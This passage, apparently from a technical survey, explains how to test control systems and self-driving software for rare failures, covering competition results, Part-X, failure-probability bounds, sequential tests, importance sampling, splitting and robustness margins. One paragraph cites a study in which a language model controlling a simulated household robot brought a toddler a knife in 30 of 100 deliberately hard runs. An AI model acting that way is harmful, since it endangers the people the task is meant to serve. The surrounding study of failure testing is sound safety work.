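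Changing only the description of the inputs can reverse a verdict. With free inputs, uniform random sampling found a violation of the transmission's first-gear requirement in only one of ten trials, after 923 runs. With constrained inputs, it found one in all ten trials, after 20.5 runs on average. For the second-gear requirement, constraining the inputs raised the number of runs needed from 4 to 74. The model and formulas were the same throughout, and no optimiser was used.

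The size of the budget has no deep justification either. Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report*, raised the limit from 300 runs in 2021 to 1,500 to compare tools more accurately on difficult problems. With constrained inputs, FReaK again found a violation of CC4 in all ten trials, but its median was about 1,200 runs. Under the 2021 limit, at least five of those trials would have ended with an unfalsified verdict.

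The competition's results for one model, SB2, do not show whether a violation is well hidden or does not exist. SB2 is one of five synthetic models, each a neural network trained on artificial traces built around a particular formula. At every moment of the first 18 s, its output must either be above 90 or drop below 50 within the next 6 s. Three tools have results for SB2, and none found a violation, even though ATheNA again had a hand-written hint. Khandait and colleagues call the model an interesting challenge for future rounds and do not state whether it has a counterexample.

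### Searching over scenes

The competition's inputs are mostly simple signals that a tester can set freely. But a tester cannot choose the signal from a self-driving car's camera or laser scanner in advance, because its readings depend on where the car has just driven. Elimelech and colleagues therefore search over environments, such as the positions of obstacles on a track, and let the simulator generate the sensor readings as the car moves.

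Their test case is a simulated car with a neural-network controller, which they trained until it apparently drove as intended. The search looks for positions of three round obstacles on a winding track that make the car leave the track or hit something. They found that failures occur only with particular combinations of obstacle positions, so the failing scenes form many small, scattered regions. A small shift of one obstacle can also send the car round the other side of it, which abruptly changes the distance to a collision. This misleads a search that relies on nearby scenes having similar distances.

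Their own method keeps every scene it has simulated in a growing tree. In 80% of steps, its best variant picks the scene that came closest to a failure. In the other 20%, it picks a scene close to a randomly drawn one, so that it doesn't stay in one area. It then moves some of the obstacles and simulates again. The new simulation can start when the car would first notice the change, since everything before then stays the same.

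On the hardest of three tracks, uniform random sampling needed an average of 240 scenes to find a failure over 20 attempts, compared with 211 for a genetic algorithm, 156 for Bayesian optimisation and 110 for the best tree search. The tree search needed about a third as much simulation as random sampling because it reuses the beginnings of earlier runs. On the easiest track, however, the genetic algorithm needed more scenes than random sampling, 96 compared with 84. Elimelech and colleagues do not claim that their method will always perform best, and say that in their experience different approaches suit different scenarios.

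If one in 240 random scenes on the hard track causes a failure, as the averages roughly suggest, a campaign of 100 random scenes would find no failures about 66% of the time. The controller would then receive an unfalsified verdict even though it crashes in some scenes.

### Part-X: estimating what the search has missed

Part-X is designed to provide more information when a search finds no violation. It divides the input space into regions, classifies each one using a statistical model of the margin, and estimates the falsification volume. The steps below use the settings from the 2025 competition.

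1. Take an undecided region, which at the start is the whole input space, and run the system at 20 points spread across it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the margins. Choose 20 more points by expected improvement, refitting the model after each run.
3. Draw 500 random points in the region and, without simulating them, compute the predicted margin minus and plus 1.96 standard deviations at each. Note the lowest of the low values and the highest of the high values. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.
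4. If the lowest value is above zero, with an allowance for sampling error, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If the highest value is below zero, classify it as violating. Otherwise cut the region in two and treat each half as a new region.
5. Spend some runs on regions that already have a classification, mostly where the model gives the highest probability of a negative margin. If the new data no longer support a classification, withdraw it and cut the region.
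6. Stop when 2,000 runs are gone, or when every region has a classification or is too small to cut. Report the estimated falsification volume with 95% bounds.

For example, if the lowest predicted margin in a region is 3 m and the standard deviation there is 1 m, the low value is 1.04 m and the region counts as satisfying. If the standard deviation were 2 m, the low value would be −0.92 m and Part-X would split the region.

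Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the misclassified volume under five assumptions. The input space must be closed and bounded, and the range of margins must be bounded. The margin may jump, but the input space must divide into regions of positive volume within which the margin is smooth. The parameters of the Gaussian process, which control how quickly the margin can vary, must be known, although in practice the software estimates them from the data. The first sample must produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check in which the model predicts points left out of the fit. The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same trace.

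The method does well on smooth test functions with two inputs. For the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisers, it estimated the area below zero as 1.628, compared with 1.626 from a large random sample. However, that area is about 40% of the input space, and rare failures are harder to test for.

The faulty braking car meets the assumption about smooth regions, since its margin is smooth both inside and outside the patch. But the Gaussian process has the same weakness as other smooth surrogates. After 40 runs it would almost certainly have missed the patch, yet it would still pass cross-validation and predict a lowest margin of about 3.4 m with little uncertainty. Part-X would classify the whole rectangle as satisfying and stop, estimating the falsification volume at about zero when the true value is one in 10,000.

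### A small volume still leaves room for a crash

Pedrielli and colleagues also tried Part-X on the F-16 ground-avoidance model. The search could vary the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. They repeated the search 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 runs per search.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Searches that found a violation, out of 50 | Estimated failing inputs per million | 95% upper bound per million |
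|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

At 2,338.4 ft, four of the 50 searches found inputs that make the aircraft hit the ground. The other 46 found none, and neither did uniform random sampling with 250,000 runs. Someone who ran only one of these searches would most likely have reported no violation.

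The estimates hardly differ between 2,338.4 ft, where a counterexample is known, and 2,338.5 ft, where none is known. An upper bound of about nine failing inputs per million is compatible with both cases. The falsification volume is the probability that one input, drawn uniformly at random, fails. Pedrielli and colleagues at one point interpret it as "the probability that a falsifying input exists", which is a different quantity. For the faulty braking car, the volume is 0.0001, although a failing input certainly exists.

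### When the upper bound is zero

In the 2025 competition, several of Part-X's bounds conflicted with other tools' results. On the F-16 model, Part-X found no violation in ten trials, and its lower and upper 95% bounds were both zero. ConBO-LS, from the same toolbox, reported a violation in all ten trials, after 123 runs on average. The other three tools with results for that model also reported a violation in all ten trials.

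The F-16 case on its own is weak evidence, because the competition's checking software did not support the model and nobody validated those violations. The conflicts for the steam condenser with free inputs, and for CC4 with either kind of input, are harder to dismiss. In these cases Part-X also found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, while FReaK's violations passed validation in all ten trials. Khandait and colleagues report the bounds but decline to analyse them in depth, so the explanation has to be inferred from the reported numbers.

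The failing regions may be tiny. A guided search can find a tiny region quickly if the margin slopes down towards it, so a small volume and ten successful trials can both be correct. ConBO-LS takes 100 starting points before it begins to choose, and a mean of 123 suggests that it then needed few guided runs. This would reconcile the F-16 violations with a tiny upper bound, such as one in a billion, but not with zero. Where the margin varies continuously, a negative margin at one input means negative margins at all sufficiently close inputs, and those inputs have a positive volume. Rounding probably doesn't explain the zero, since the table uses scientific notation, in which one in a billion would appear as 1.00E-09.

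The tools may also have searched different input spaces. With free inputs, each team picks its own control points, so FReaK's violations of the steam-condenser requirement may be signals that Part-X's control points could not produce. The F-16 model takes no input signals, only three starting angles with fixed ranges. But the competition report does not give the starting altitude, so the teams may have used different ones, and the earlier experiment shows that a change of less than a foot can determine whether a search finds a violation. This explanation does not apply to CC4 with constrained inputs, because the organisers fixed the input format for everyone.

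The statistical model is a more likely cause there. The constrained CC4 input has 20 throttle values and 20 brake values, so Part-X has to model a 40-dimensional space, and it starts with 20 points. Twenty points can hardly show how the margin varies in each dimension. Pedrielli and colleagues list higher dimensions as future work.

The way the bounds are computed may add to the problem. In the F-16 altitude experiment, the published upper bounds match the average of the 50 volume estimates plus 1.96 times their standard deviation. Such a bound reflects how much the estimates vary between searches. If every search misses the same region and estimates zero, the standard deviation and the upper bound are also zero. If the competition figures come from the same calculation, an upper bound of zero may mean only that all ten searches estimated zero.

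Part-X's estimates can be checked directly on the second-gear requirement, because uniform random sampling measures the volume of violating inputs without a model. With constrained inputs, random sampling broke that requirement in all ten trials, after 74 runs on average, so a little over 1% of random inputs must violate it. Part-X's upper bound of zero for the same requirement is therefore wrong, whether because of the model, the calculation or a reporting error. This means the zeros for the F-16, the steam condenser and CC4 add almost nothing to the fact that Part-X found no violation.

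Part-X's map of regions may be more useful than its bounds. Pedrielli and colleagues suggest continuing the search in the regions where a violation is still most likely according to the model. Part-X can also classify regions using existing runs from another tool. A next step for the F-16 model would be to rerun the ConBO-LS inputs in the exact set-up that Part-X used. If the aircraft hits the ground in that set-up too, the engineers will know which region Part-X classified wrongly.

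## How many clean runs bound the probability of failure?

Independent random runs support a simpler bound than Part-X's, and it needs no statistical model of the margin. Suppose a system fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from a fixed distribution. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean campaign would be unlikely, so a tester who gets one can rule out high values of p. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

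upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 clean runs, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%.

The 95% means that if many testers ran campaigns of this size on systems with the same p, at most 5% of them would get a clean campaign and report a bound below p. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound in one particular campaign, since that claim would require a prior belief about p.

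Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many runs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated highway scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The 2,000 plain random runs took 26 hours, about 47 seconds each, and none ended in a collision. The collision probability in that scenario is therefore below 0.15%, at 95% confidence and under the assumed sensor noise. The table shows what tighter bounds would take at the same speed.

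| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% bound at 47 s a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 39 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 16 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 4.5 years |

AT1 requires the transmission model's speed to stay below 120. None of the 15,000 random runs violated it, so at 95% confidence the probability that a random run violates AT1 is at most about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. FReaK's counterexamples are consistent with this bound, since inputs that violate AT1 can exist and still be this rare under random sampling.

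The bound can also hold for a system with a known fault. The braking car fails with probability 0.01% on each uniform run, so 1,500 runs miss the fault 86% of the time. When they do, the tester correctly reports a failure probability below 0.2%.

### Campaigns with some failures

When some runs fail, the standard tool is the exact binomial interval, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of n runs fail. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which k or more failures would:

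Σ C(n, i) pᵢ-term from i = 0 to k, at p = upper limit, equals 0.025

Σ C(n, i) pᵢ-term from i = k to n, at p = lower limit, equals 0.025

Here the pᵢ-term is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and C(n, i) counts the ways to choose which i runs fail. A tester who wants only an upper bound uses the full 5% in the first equation, which becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 again when k = 0.

A tester can still claim a failure probability below one in a thousand after one failure in about 4,740 runs, or two in about 6,300, if the number of runs was fixed in advance. For a requirement such as "never hit a pedestrian", the first failure makes the verdict "falsified", but the failure rate may still help engineers decide what to repair first.

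Measuring a low failure rate precisely takes far more runs than bounding it, because the precision depends on the number of failures observed. With k failures, the relative standard error is roughly 1/√k, so a relative error of 1% requires about 10,000 failures. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a one-in-a-thousand event, which takes 10 million runs to estimate with that precision.

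The simulations in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) took three weeks on a computer cluster. They covered four scenarios in which a car with noisy sensors meets another vehicle at an intersection. The rarest kind of failure occurred 1,028 times in 707.2 million runs, which gives an exact interval of 1.37 to 1.55 failures per million. The simulator was much simpler than the one Warner and colleagues used, which takes 47 seconds a run. At that speed, 707.2 million runs would take one machine about a thousand years.

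### A hundred episodes on ten tasks

These formulas assume independent runs from one distribution, and many campaigns do not meet that condition. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or loading a washing machine, with ten scored episodes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent draws, the exact 95% interval for its failure rate would be 29% to 49%.

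However, results within a task resemble each other. The model succeeded in all 30 episodes on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor, and in none of the ten laundry episodes. An eleventh piano episode would therefore add little evidence about household tasks in general, much less than an eleventh task would.

The other six tasks had 31 successes in 60 episodes. A rough calculation can assume that the model did about equally well on all six, which makes the tasks as similar as the known results permit. Treating the ten task scores as the data, rather than the hundred episodes, then gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 61% for the failure rate on tasks of this general kind. Under this assumption, the hundred episodes give about as much information as 24 independent ones.

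The practice before the scored episodes is a second source of dependence. The model practised each task five times and wrote notes and code, and all ten scored episodes started from copies of the same files, so one bad note could spoil all ten. To estimate the failure rate of the model, rather than of one set of notes, a tester has to repeat the practice as well.

The problem can be worse when the runs differ only superficially. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises a set of 52 driving scenarios in which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 varied only in objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive. If a car passed all 52, the formula would give an upper bound of 5.6% on the probability of failure, but 4 independent passes support a bound of 53%.

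### Deciding when to stop

If a tester fixes the number of runs in advance, most of them may be unnecessary, since a few dozen are enough to show that a system is very bad. In sequential testing, the tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The tester chooses a failure rate to accept, say 1 in 10,000, and one to reject, say 1 in 1,000, and allows a 5% chance of error in each direction. A score tracks how much more likely the results are under the higher rate than under the lower one. It starts at zero, rises by ln(0.001/0.0001) ≈ 2.30 with each failure and falls by 0.0009 with each pass. The tester rejects the system if the score reaches 2.94 (ln 19) and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94.

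A system with no failures is accepted after 3,270 runs. One early failure raises that to about 5,830 runs, and a system that fails twice within the first 1,800 runs is rejected. A system that fails in a tenth of its runs would usually be rejected after about 20.

An improvised stopping rule can make almost any system pass. Suppose a tester runs a system that fails once in a thousand runs on average, and restarts the count after each failure without changing the software. The tester will eventually see 2,995 clean runs in a row, after about 19,000 runs on average. If the tester reports only that streak, the claimed bound on the failure probability will contradict the full record.

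Statistical model checking applies such methods to formal specifications. A monitor judges each randomly drawn run against the specification, and a statistical rule determines when to stop and what to conclude. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use it in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* to check neural networks that control a cart with a balancing pole and a quadrotor drone. They require 99% confidence that the network violates a safety or performance requirement in at most 1% of scenarios. This takes 459 clean runs by the zero-failure formula.

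### Twenty versions and one clean campaign

When a network fails the check, Curcio and colleagues add the failing scenarios to its training set, retrain it, and restart the verification from scratch. They state that the guarantee covers only the final network. Restarting is right after any repair, but it doesn't remove the effect of having had many attempts.

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a driving system, each of which fails once in a thousand runs, and gives each version its own 2,995 fresh runs. Each has a 5% chance of a clean campaign. The chance that at least one of them gets through is

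1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the company releases the first version with a clean campaign, it will probably release one of these and report a failure probability below one in a thousand at 95% confidence. The report would apply the formula correctly, but the company selected the version for the result that the formula treats as evidence. At 99% confidence, 30 successive attempts by networks that each fail just over 1% of the time would still have about a 26% chance of producing a pass.

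One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. With 20 versions and a total error of 5%, each version is allowed 0.25%, which raises the number of clean runs it needs from 2,995 to 5,989. Running about twice as many tests is feasible if the company plans for it, but it can't apply the correction properly without a count of the failed versions.

The inputs also have to be new each time. If engineers reuse the same 2,995 inputs, they will gradually fix the failures on those inputs, and the twentieth version may pass because they fitted it to the test. This matters particularly for driving software, which *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) describes as being developed in a repeated cycle of finding problems, fixing them and releasing the next version. The paper stresses the need to estimate the failure rate before each release.

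### Where the inputs come from

A bound on the failure probability is valid only for the distribution the test inputs came from. If the tester knows how much the distribution on the road can differ from it, a weaker bound can still apply there. If no input is more than M times as likely on the road as in the test, the failure probability on the road is at most M times the failure probability in the test.

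The faulty braking car reaches that limit if it encounters only speeds from 24 to 25 m/s and distances from 70 to 75 m. That range is one ninetieth of the rectangle, so M is 90, and the car's failure probability is 90 times as high as in a uniform test. If the test shows a failure probability below one in a thousand, the probability on that road could still be up to 9%. If the road contains inputs that the test could never draw, such as wet surfaces, no finite M exists and the test's bound does not apply to that road.

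When tests use harder inputs than a system would meet in ordinary use, the failure rate they measure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. In Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues' *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), a language model controlling a simulated household robot brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The exact interval is 21% to 40%, but it applies to a scenario built to bring out failures, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that their results do not reflect real-world rates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* points out a similar problem in the public rankings of the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used driving benchmark, which adds up failures from ordinary and critical situations with no explanation of how the number of each relates to its frequency on real roads.

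Guided searches change the distribution they sample from as they go, so their failure rates reveal even less about the probability of failure. Warner and colleagues also ran two such searches on the truck planner. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to add noise to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is, and rewards it for causing collisions using noise that is likely to occur. Of 300 runs with the trained agent, 94.6% ended in a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, and 3.1% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 plain random runs, so both percentages are far above its failure rate under the assumed noise.

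A guided search that finds nothing is no better as an input to the formula, because its runs are not independent draws.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Testers can use runs from a different distribution if they know exactly how it differs. An early driving study, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), argued for estimating a probability instead of attempting a proof, partly because correct driving is hard to define. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may have done the right thing. The study estimated how often a safety measure, such as the time left before a collision, falls below a threshold in standard traffic. Plain sampling is too slow for this when accidents are rare.

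Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that produces more failures than the real distribution p, and gives each failure a weight to compensate:

estimate = (1/n) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The term 1[xᵢ fails] is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one. A failing input that is 50 times as likely under q as under p counts as 1/50 of a failure. On average, this weighting exactly cancels the effect of sampling from q instead of p, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that q can produce every failing input that p can.

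Suppose a tester suspects that the braking car has a fault between 24 and 25 m/s and between 70 and 75 m. The tester draws half of the inputs from that box and half from the whole rectangle. Inputs in the box are now 45.5 times as likely as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 90), so each failure there counts as 1/45.5 of a failure. In 10,000 runs, about 45 will fail, and the estimated failure probability will be near (45.5/45.5)/10,000 = 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 15%. Plain sampling would produce one failure on average in 10,000 runs, and none in 37% of such campaigns.

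Testers rarely have such a good guess, so several methods try to learn q from the runs. The cross-entropy method, as Corso and colleagues describe it, starts with q near p, draws a batch of inputs, and selects those with the lowest margins, typically 1% to 20% of the batch. It then adjusts the parameters of q to make similar inputs more likely, and repeats until the batch contains failures. The final runs use the weights above.

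*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole traffic scenes. It proposes a simulated driving test, based on recorded traffic, in which the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do. The weights then convert the observed crashes into a crash rate for normal traffic, though this rate depends on how well the traffic model matches real drivers. The paper also cites a finding that more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is a reason not to test only on extreme cases.

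*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) compared importance sampling with the usual binomial method on adaptive cruise control. The test used starting states that a deliberately inaccurate model had classed as safe, although from some of them the following car hit the car in front within 10 seconds. The failure probability was estimated at 0.00845 from a reference run of 100 million samples. Taking ten times as many samples reduced the error of the importance-sampling estimate almost tenfold, compared with about threefold for the binomial method, whose error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

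Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, warn that a bad choice of q can give an estimate with more variance than plain sampling. Their method assumes that the noise distribution is known, and all the methods in this section make some form of this assumption.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

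Multilevel splitting avoids having to write down q. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, using a falling series of margin levels ε₁ > ε₂ > … > ε_K, where the last level is the boundary of failure:

P(failure) = P(margin < ε₁) × P(margin < ε₂ | margin < ε₁) × … × P(margin < ε_K | margin < ε_(K−1))

The vertical bar means "given that". The usual procedure works as follows.

1. Draw N inputs from p, simulate them, and sort them by margin.
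2. Keep the lowest tenth, and set the first level at the highest margin among them.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again. Move each copy a number of random steps, accepting steps in a way that preserves the relative likelihoods under p and never lets the margin rise above the level.
4. Sort again and repeat until a tenth or more of the inputs are failures.
5. Multiply the fractions together.

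Six steps, each with a fraction of one tenth, reach a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 inputs and ten random moves per copy, this takes about 51,000 simulations, while a zero-failure bound at that level needs 3.0 million clean runs.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with specifications in signal temporal logic, and reports that the combination did better than plain sampling and two forms of importance sampling on a range of driving requirements. It suggests this is because importance sampling tends to suit failures caused by a single bad moment, while driving failures often build up from many small errors.

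Industry engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use techniques similar to splitting in their scenario testing, but still have serious difficulty with scenarios that have many parameters. Corso and colleagues consider splitting better suited to many dimensions than the cross-entropy method, so the difficulty evidently affects even the stronger of the two methods.

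Splitting also relies on the margin to guide it towards failures, so it would have the same problem as an optimiser with the faulty braking car. Unless a copy happened to land in the faulty patch, the levels would fall towards 3.42 m and never reach zero, while the estimated probability of failure would shrink towards zero.

### A region that the sampler never visits

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) contains a theorem showing how an unbiased estimate can be far too low without any visible sign. For example, let x be the crosswind on a drone, in standard deviations from its mean, with positive values for wind from the left. The drone crashes if x is above 3 or below −2. The tester has discovered only the crashes above 3, and draws the wind from a normal distribution centred on 3.

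About half of the runs now crash, so the estimate converges quickly. After 10,000 runs it is about 0.00135, with a reported standard error of roughly 2%. This accurately estimates the probability of a crash in wind from the left, but the true total probability of a crash is 0.0241, about 18 times as high, because wind from the right causes most of the crashes.

The 10,000 runs give no sign of the error. Under the tester's distribution, a wind below −2 occurs about three times in ten million runs. A single such run would have a weight of at least 36,000 and would push the estimated probability above 3, an impossible value. The estimate is unbiased only because these rare overestimates, averaged over millions of campaigns, offset the many campaigns that come out too low. A small reported error therefore means that the runs gave similar results, which can happen because all their winds came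 from the same side of the distribution.

In this example, plain sampling would have found the problem, with about 241 crashes in 10,000 runs. With much rarer failures, it would find nothing. Arief and colleagues tested a mathematical example with two failure regions and, at one setting, a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell-shaped distribution found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though their reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method that used two bell-shaped distributions did well, which fits the observation in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) that efficient estimation often needs a sampling distribution with several peaks. But the tester has to choose a distribution with enough peaks without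 knowing how many failure regions there are.

Arief and colleagues aim for an upper bound. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to compute the probability of that larger region. The guarantee requires that every input more extreme than a failing one also cause a failure. This is plausible for wind or sensor noise in many systems, but the faulty braking car violates it, failing at 24.6 m/s and passing at 25 m/s.

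Drawing some of the runs from p itself is a safeguard that requires less simulation. If 5,000 plain runs reveal no failures outside the known region, unknown failures have a probability of at most about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. These runs would expose the drone's other weakness immediately, but if the target is one in a million, unknown failures could still be hundreds of times more likely than the target.

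### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of life-critical software, such as one failure in a billion hours of flight. Under the zero-failure bound, ruling out a higher rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If a tester initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then observes t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of a thousand more. Confidence in a billion hours would need evidence on the same scale, from testing or other sources.

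Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

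That distance is now achievable. According to Liu and colleagues, Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. A fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover about 275 million miles in a year. But those miles count as one test only if the software stays the same throughout. If a new version is released every month and miles driven on earlier versions don't count, each version gets about 23 million miles. Driving that far without a death rules out only rates above about 13 deaths per 100 million miles, twelve times the rate for human drivers. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to collect the necessary billions of miles by brute force even in simulation, so they use importance sampling.

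Recent work on learned robot controllers deals with much higher failure rates, where plain sampling is enough. Curcio and colleagues trained their networks on a small region of starting states and gradually enlarged it, keeping each enlargement only if the network passed the statistical check. The final regions for the cart and the drone were 6 and 224 times as large, respectively, as the ones they could certify mathematically. Networks from four standard learning methods all failed the check even though training had converged. In the original regions, they violated the requirements in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios with the cart and 5.3% to 47.6% with the drone.

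Curcio and colleagues bound failures at 1% of scenarios, which is far looser than an aviation requirement. A drone that fails in 1% of independent flights has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred flights. The limit also applies to starting states drawn uniformly from the whole enlarged region. If the drone's region grew 224-fold in volume, the original region makes up only 0.45% of it, so a network could fail from every state in the original region and still satisfy the 1% limit. Curcio and colleagues also report results for the original region alone, where their networks had no violations.

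## What does a robustness margin guarantee?

A bound on the failure probability depends only on whether each run passes or fails, so a car that stops with 2 cm to spare counts the same as one that stops with 20 m to spare. The robustness margin distinguishes the two. It also provides a separate guarantee about traces that differ slightly from the simulated one.

### From a trace to a number

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines the margin with one rule for each part of a formula. For a basic condition such as gap ≥ 2 m, the margin is the signed distance from the current value to the edge of the permitted range, positive inside the range and negative outside it. A gap of 7 m has a margin of 5 m, and a gap of 1.5 m has a margin of −0.5 m. The other rules combine these margins.

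| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| if A, then B | the larger of B's margin and A's reversed margin |
| always A, within a time interval | the smallest margin of A in the interval |
| eventually A, within a time interval | the largest margin of A in the interval |

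"A and B" fails if either part fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two. "A or B" fails only if both parts fail, so its margin is the larger. "Always" works like an "and" over every moment in the interval, and "eventually" works like an "or" over the same moments.

In one run, the correct braking car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 80 m. The gap is 70 m when braking begins, 46.75 m at 2 s, and 36.67 m when the car stops at 3.83 s. Subtracting the required 2 m from these four gaps gives margins of 78, 68, 44.75 and 34.67 m. The run's margin for □[0,10] (gap ≥ 2) is the smallest of these, 34.67 m.

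Suppose the car must also come within 40 m of the obstacle at some moment in the 10 s, so that it can't pass the test by stopping much too early. The margin of this condition at each moment is 40 m minus the gap, and "eventually" takes the largest of these values, 3.33 m. The two requirements together have a margin of 3.33 m, because the run satisfies the second one only narrowly.

### Two theorems about the margin

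Fainekos and Pappas prove that a trace with a positive margin satisfies the requirement and a trace with a negative margin violates it. A margin of zero does not determine the verdict. For example, a gap of exactly 2 m satisfies "gap ≥ 2" and violates "gap > 2", but the margin is zero in both cases.

Their other theorem covers traces that nobody has simulated. Any trace that stays closer to the simulated one than the size of the margin, at every moment, gets the same verdict. At 25 m/s and 70 m, the correct braking car has a margin of 3.42 m, so any trace whose gap always differs from the simulated gap by less than 3.42 m also satisfies the requirement, whatever causes the difference. Someone still has to show that the physical car's trace stays that close.

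The theorem applies to failures too. If the simulator lets the car drive through the obstacle, the faulty car's run at 24.6 m/s and 71.2 m has a margin of −18.1 m, so every trace within 18.1 m of that run is also a violation.

If the gap changes by less than 3.42 m at every moment, the margin of "gap ≥ 2" also changes by less than 3.42 m. The remaining steps in computing the margin take the smallest or largest of several numbers or reverse a sign, and none of these makes the change larger. The margin of the whole formula therefore changes by less than 3.42 m and stays positive.

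The two traces have to be close to each other at every moment, so a short delay can count as a large difference. At 25 m/s, braking 0.2 s late makes the final gap 5 m smaller, which exceeds the margin.

### When the number is really a distance

The theorem about nearby traces requires the margin of every basic condition to be a true distance. Many tools do not calculate that distance. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) defines the margin of f(x) > 0 as the value of f(x). The sign is still correct, and for a condition like "gap ≥ 2" the value is also a distance.

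The margin a tool reports can differ from the distance to a violation when a condition combines several signals. Suppose a car's gap to the car in front, in metres, must be at least 1.4 times its speed in m/s. If the gap exceeds this minimum by 5 m, the tool reports a margin of 5. But reducing the gap by 2.5 m and raising the speed by 2.5 m/s lowers the margin by 6, which breaks the requirement. The distance formula that Fainekos and Pappas give for such conditions divides the 5 by √(1 + 1.4²), which gives 2.9. This is the straight-line distance to a violation, counting 1 m and 1 m/s as equal. Measured the same way, the combined change in gap and speed is 3.5, which is more than 2.9 but less than the reported 5.

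Even when the margin of each basic condition is a true distance, the margin of the whole formula can be too small, though never too large. In one published example, a signal stays at 0 and must at every moment lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each part has a margin of 1, so the whole formula does too. But the two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 to break the requirement. For a satisfied formula that contains only "and" and "always", the margin is exact, so the braking car's 3.42 m is its true distance from a violation.

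### Between the samples

A simulator records a trace only at discrete times, so it could miss a violation between two samples. For most ARCH-COMP models, Khandait and colleagues specify one sample every 0.01 s. A robustness margin can rule out violations between samples if the tester knows how fast the signal can change.

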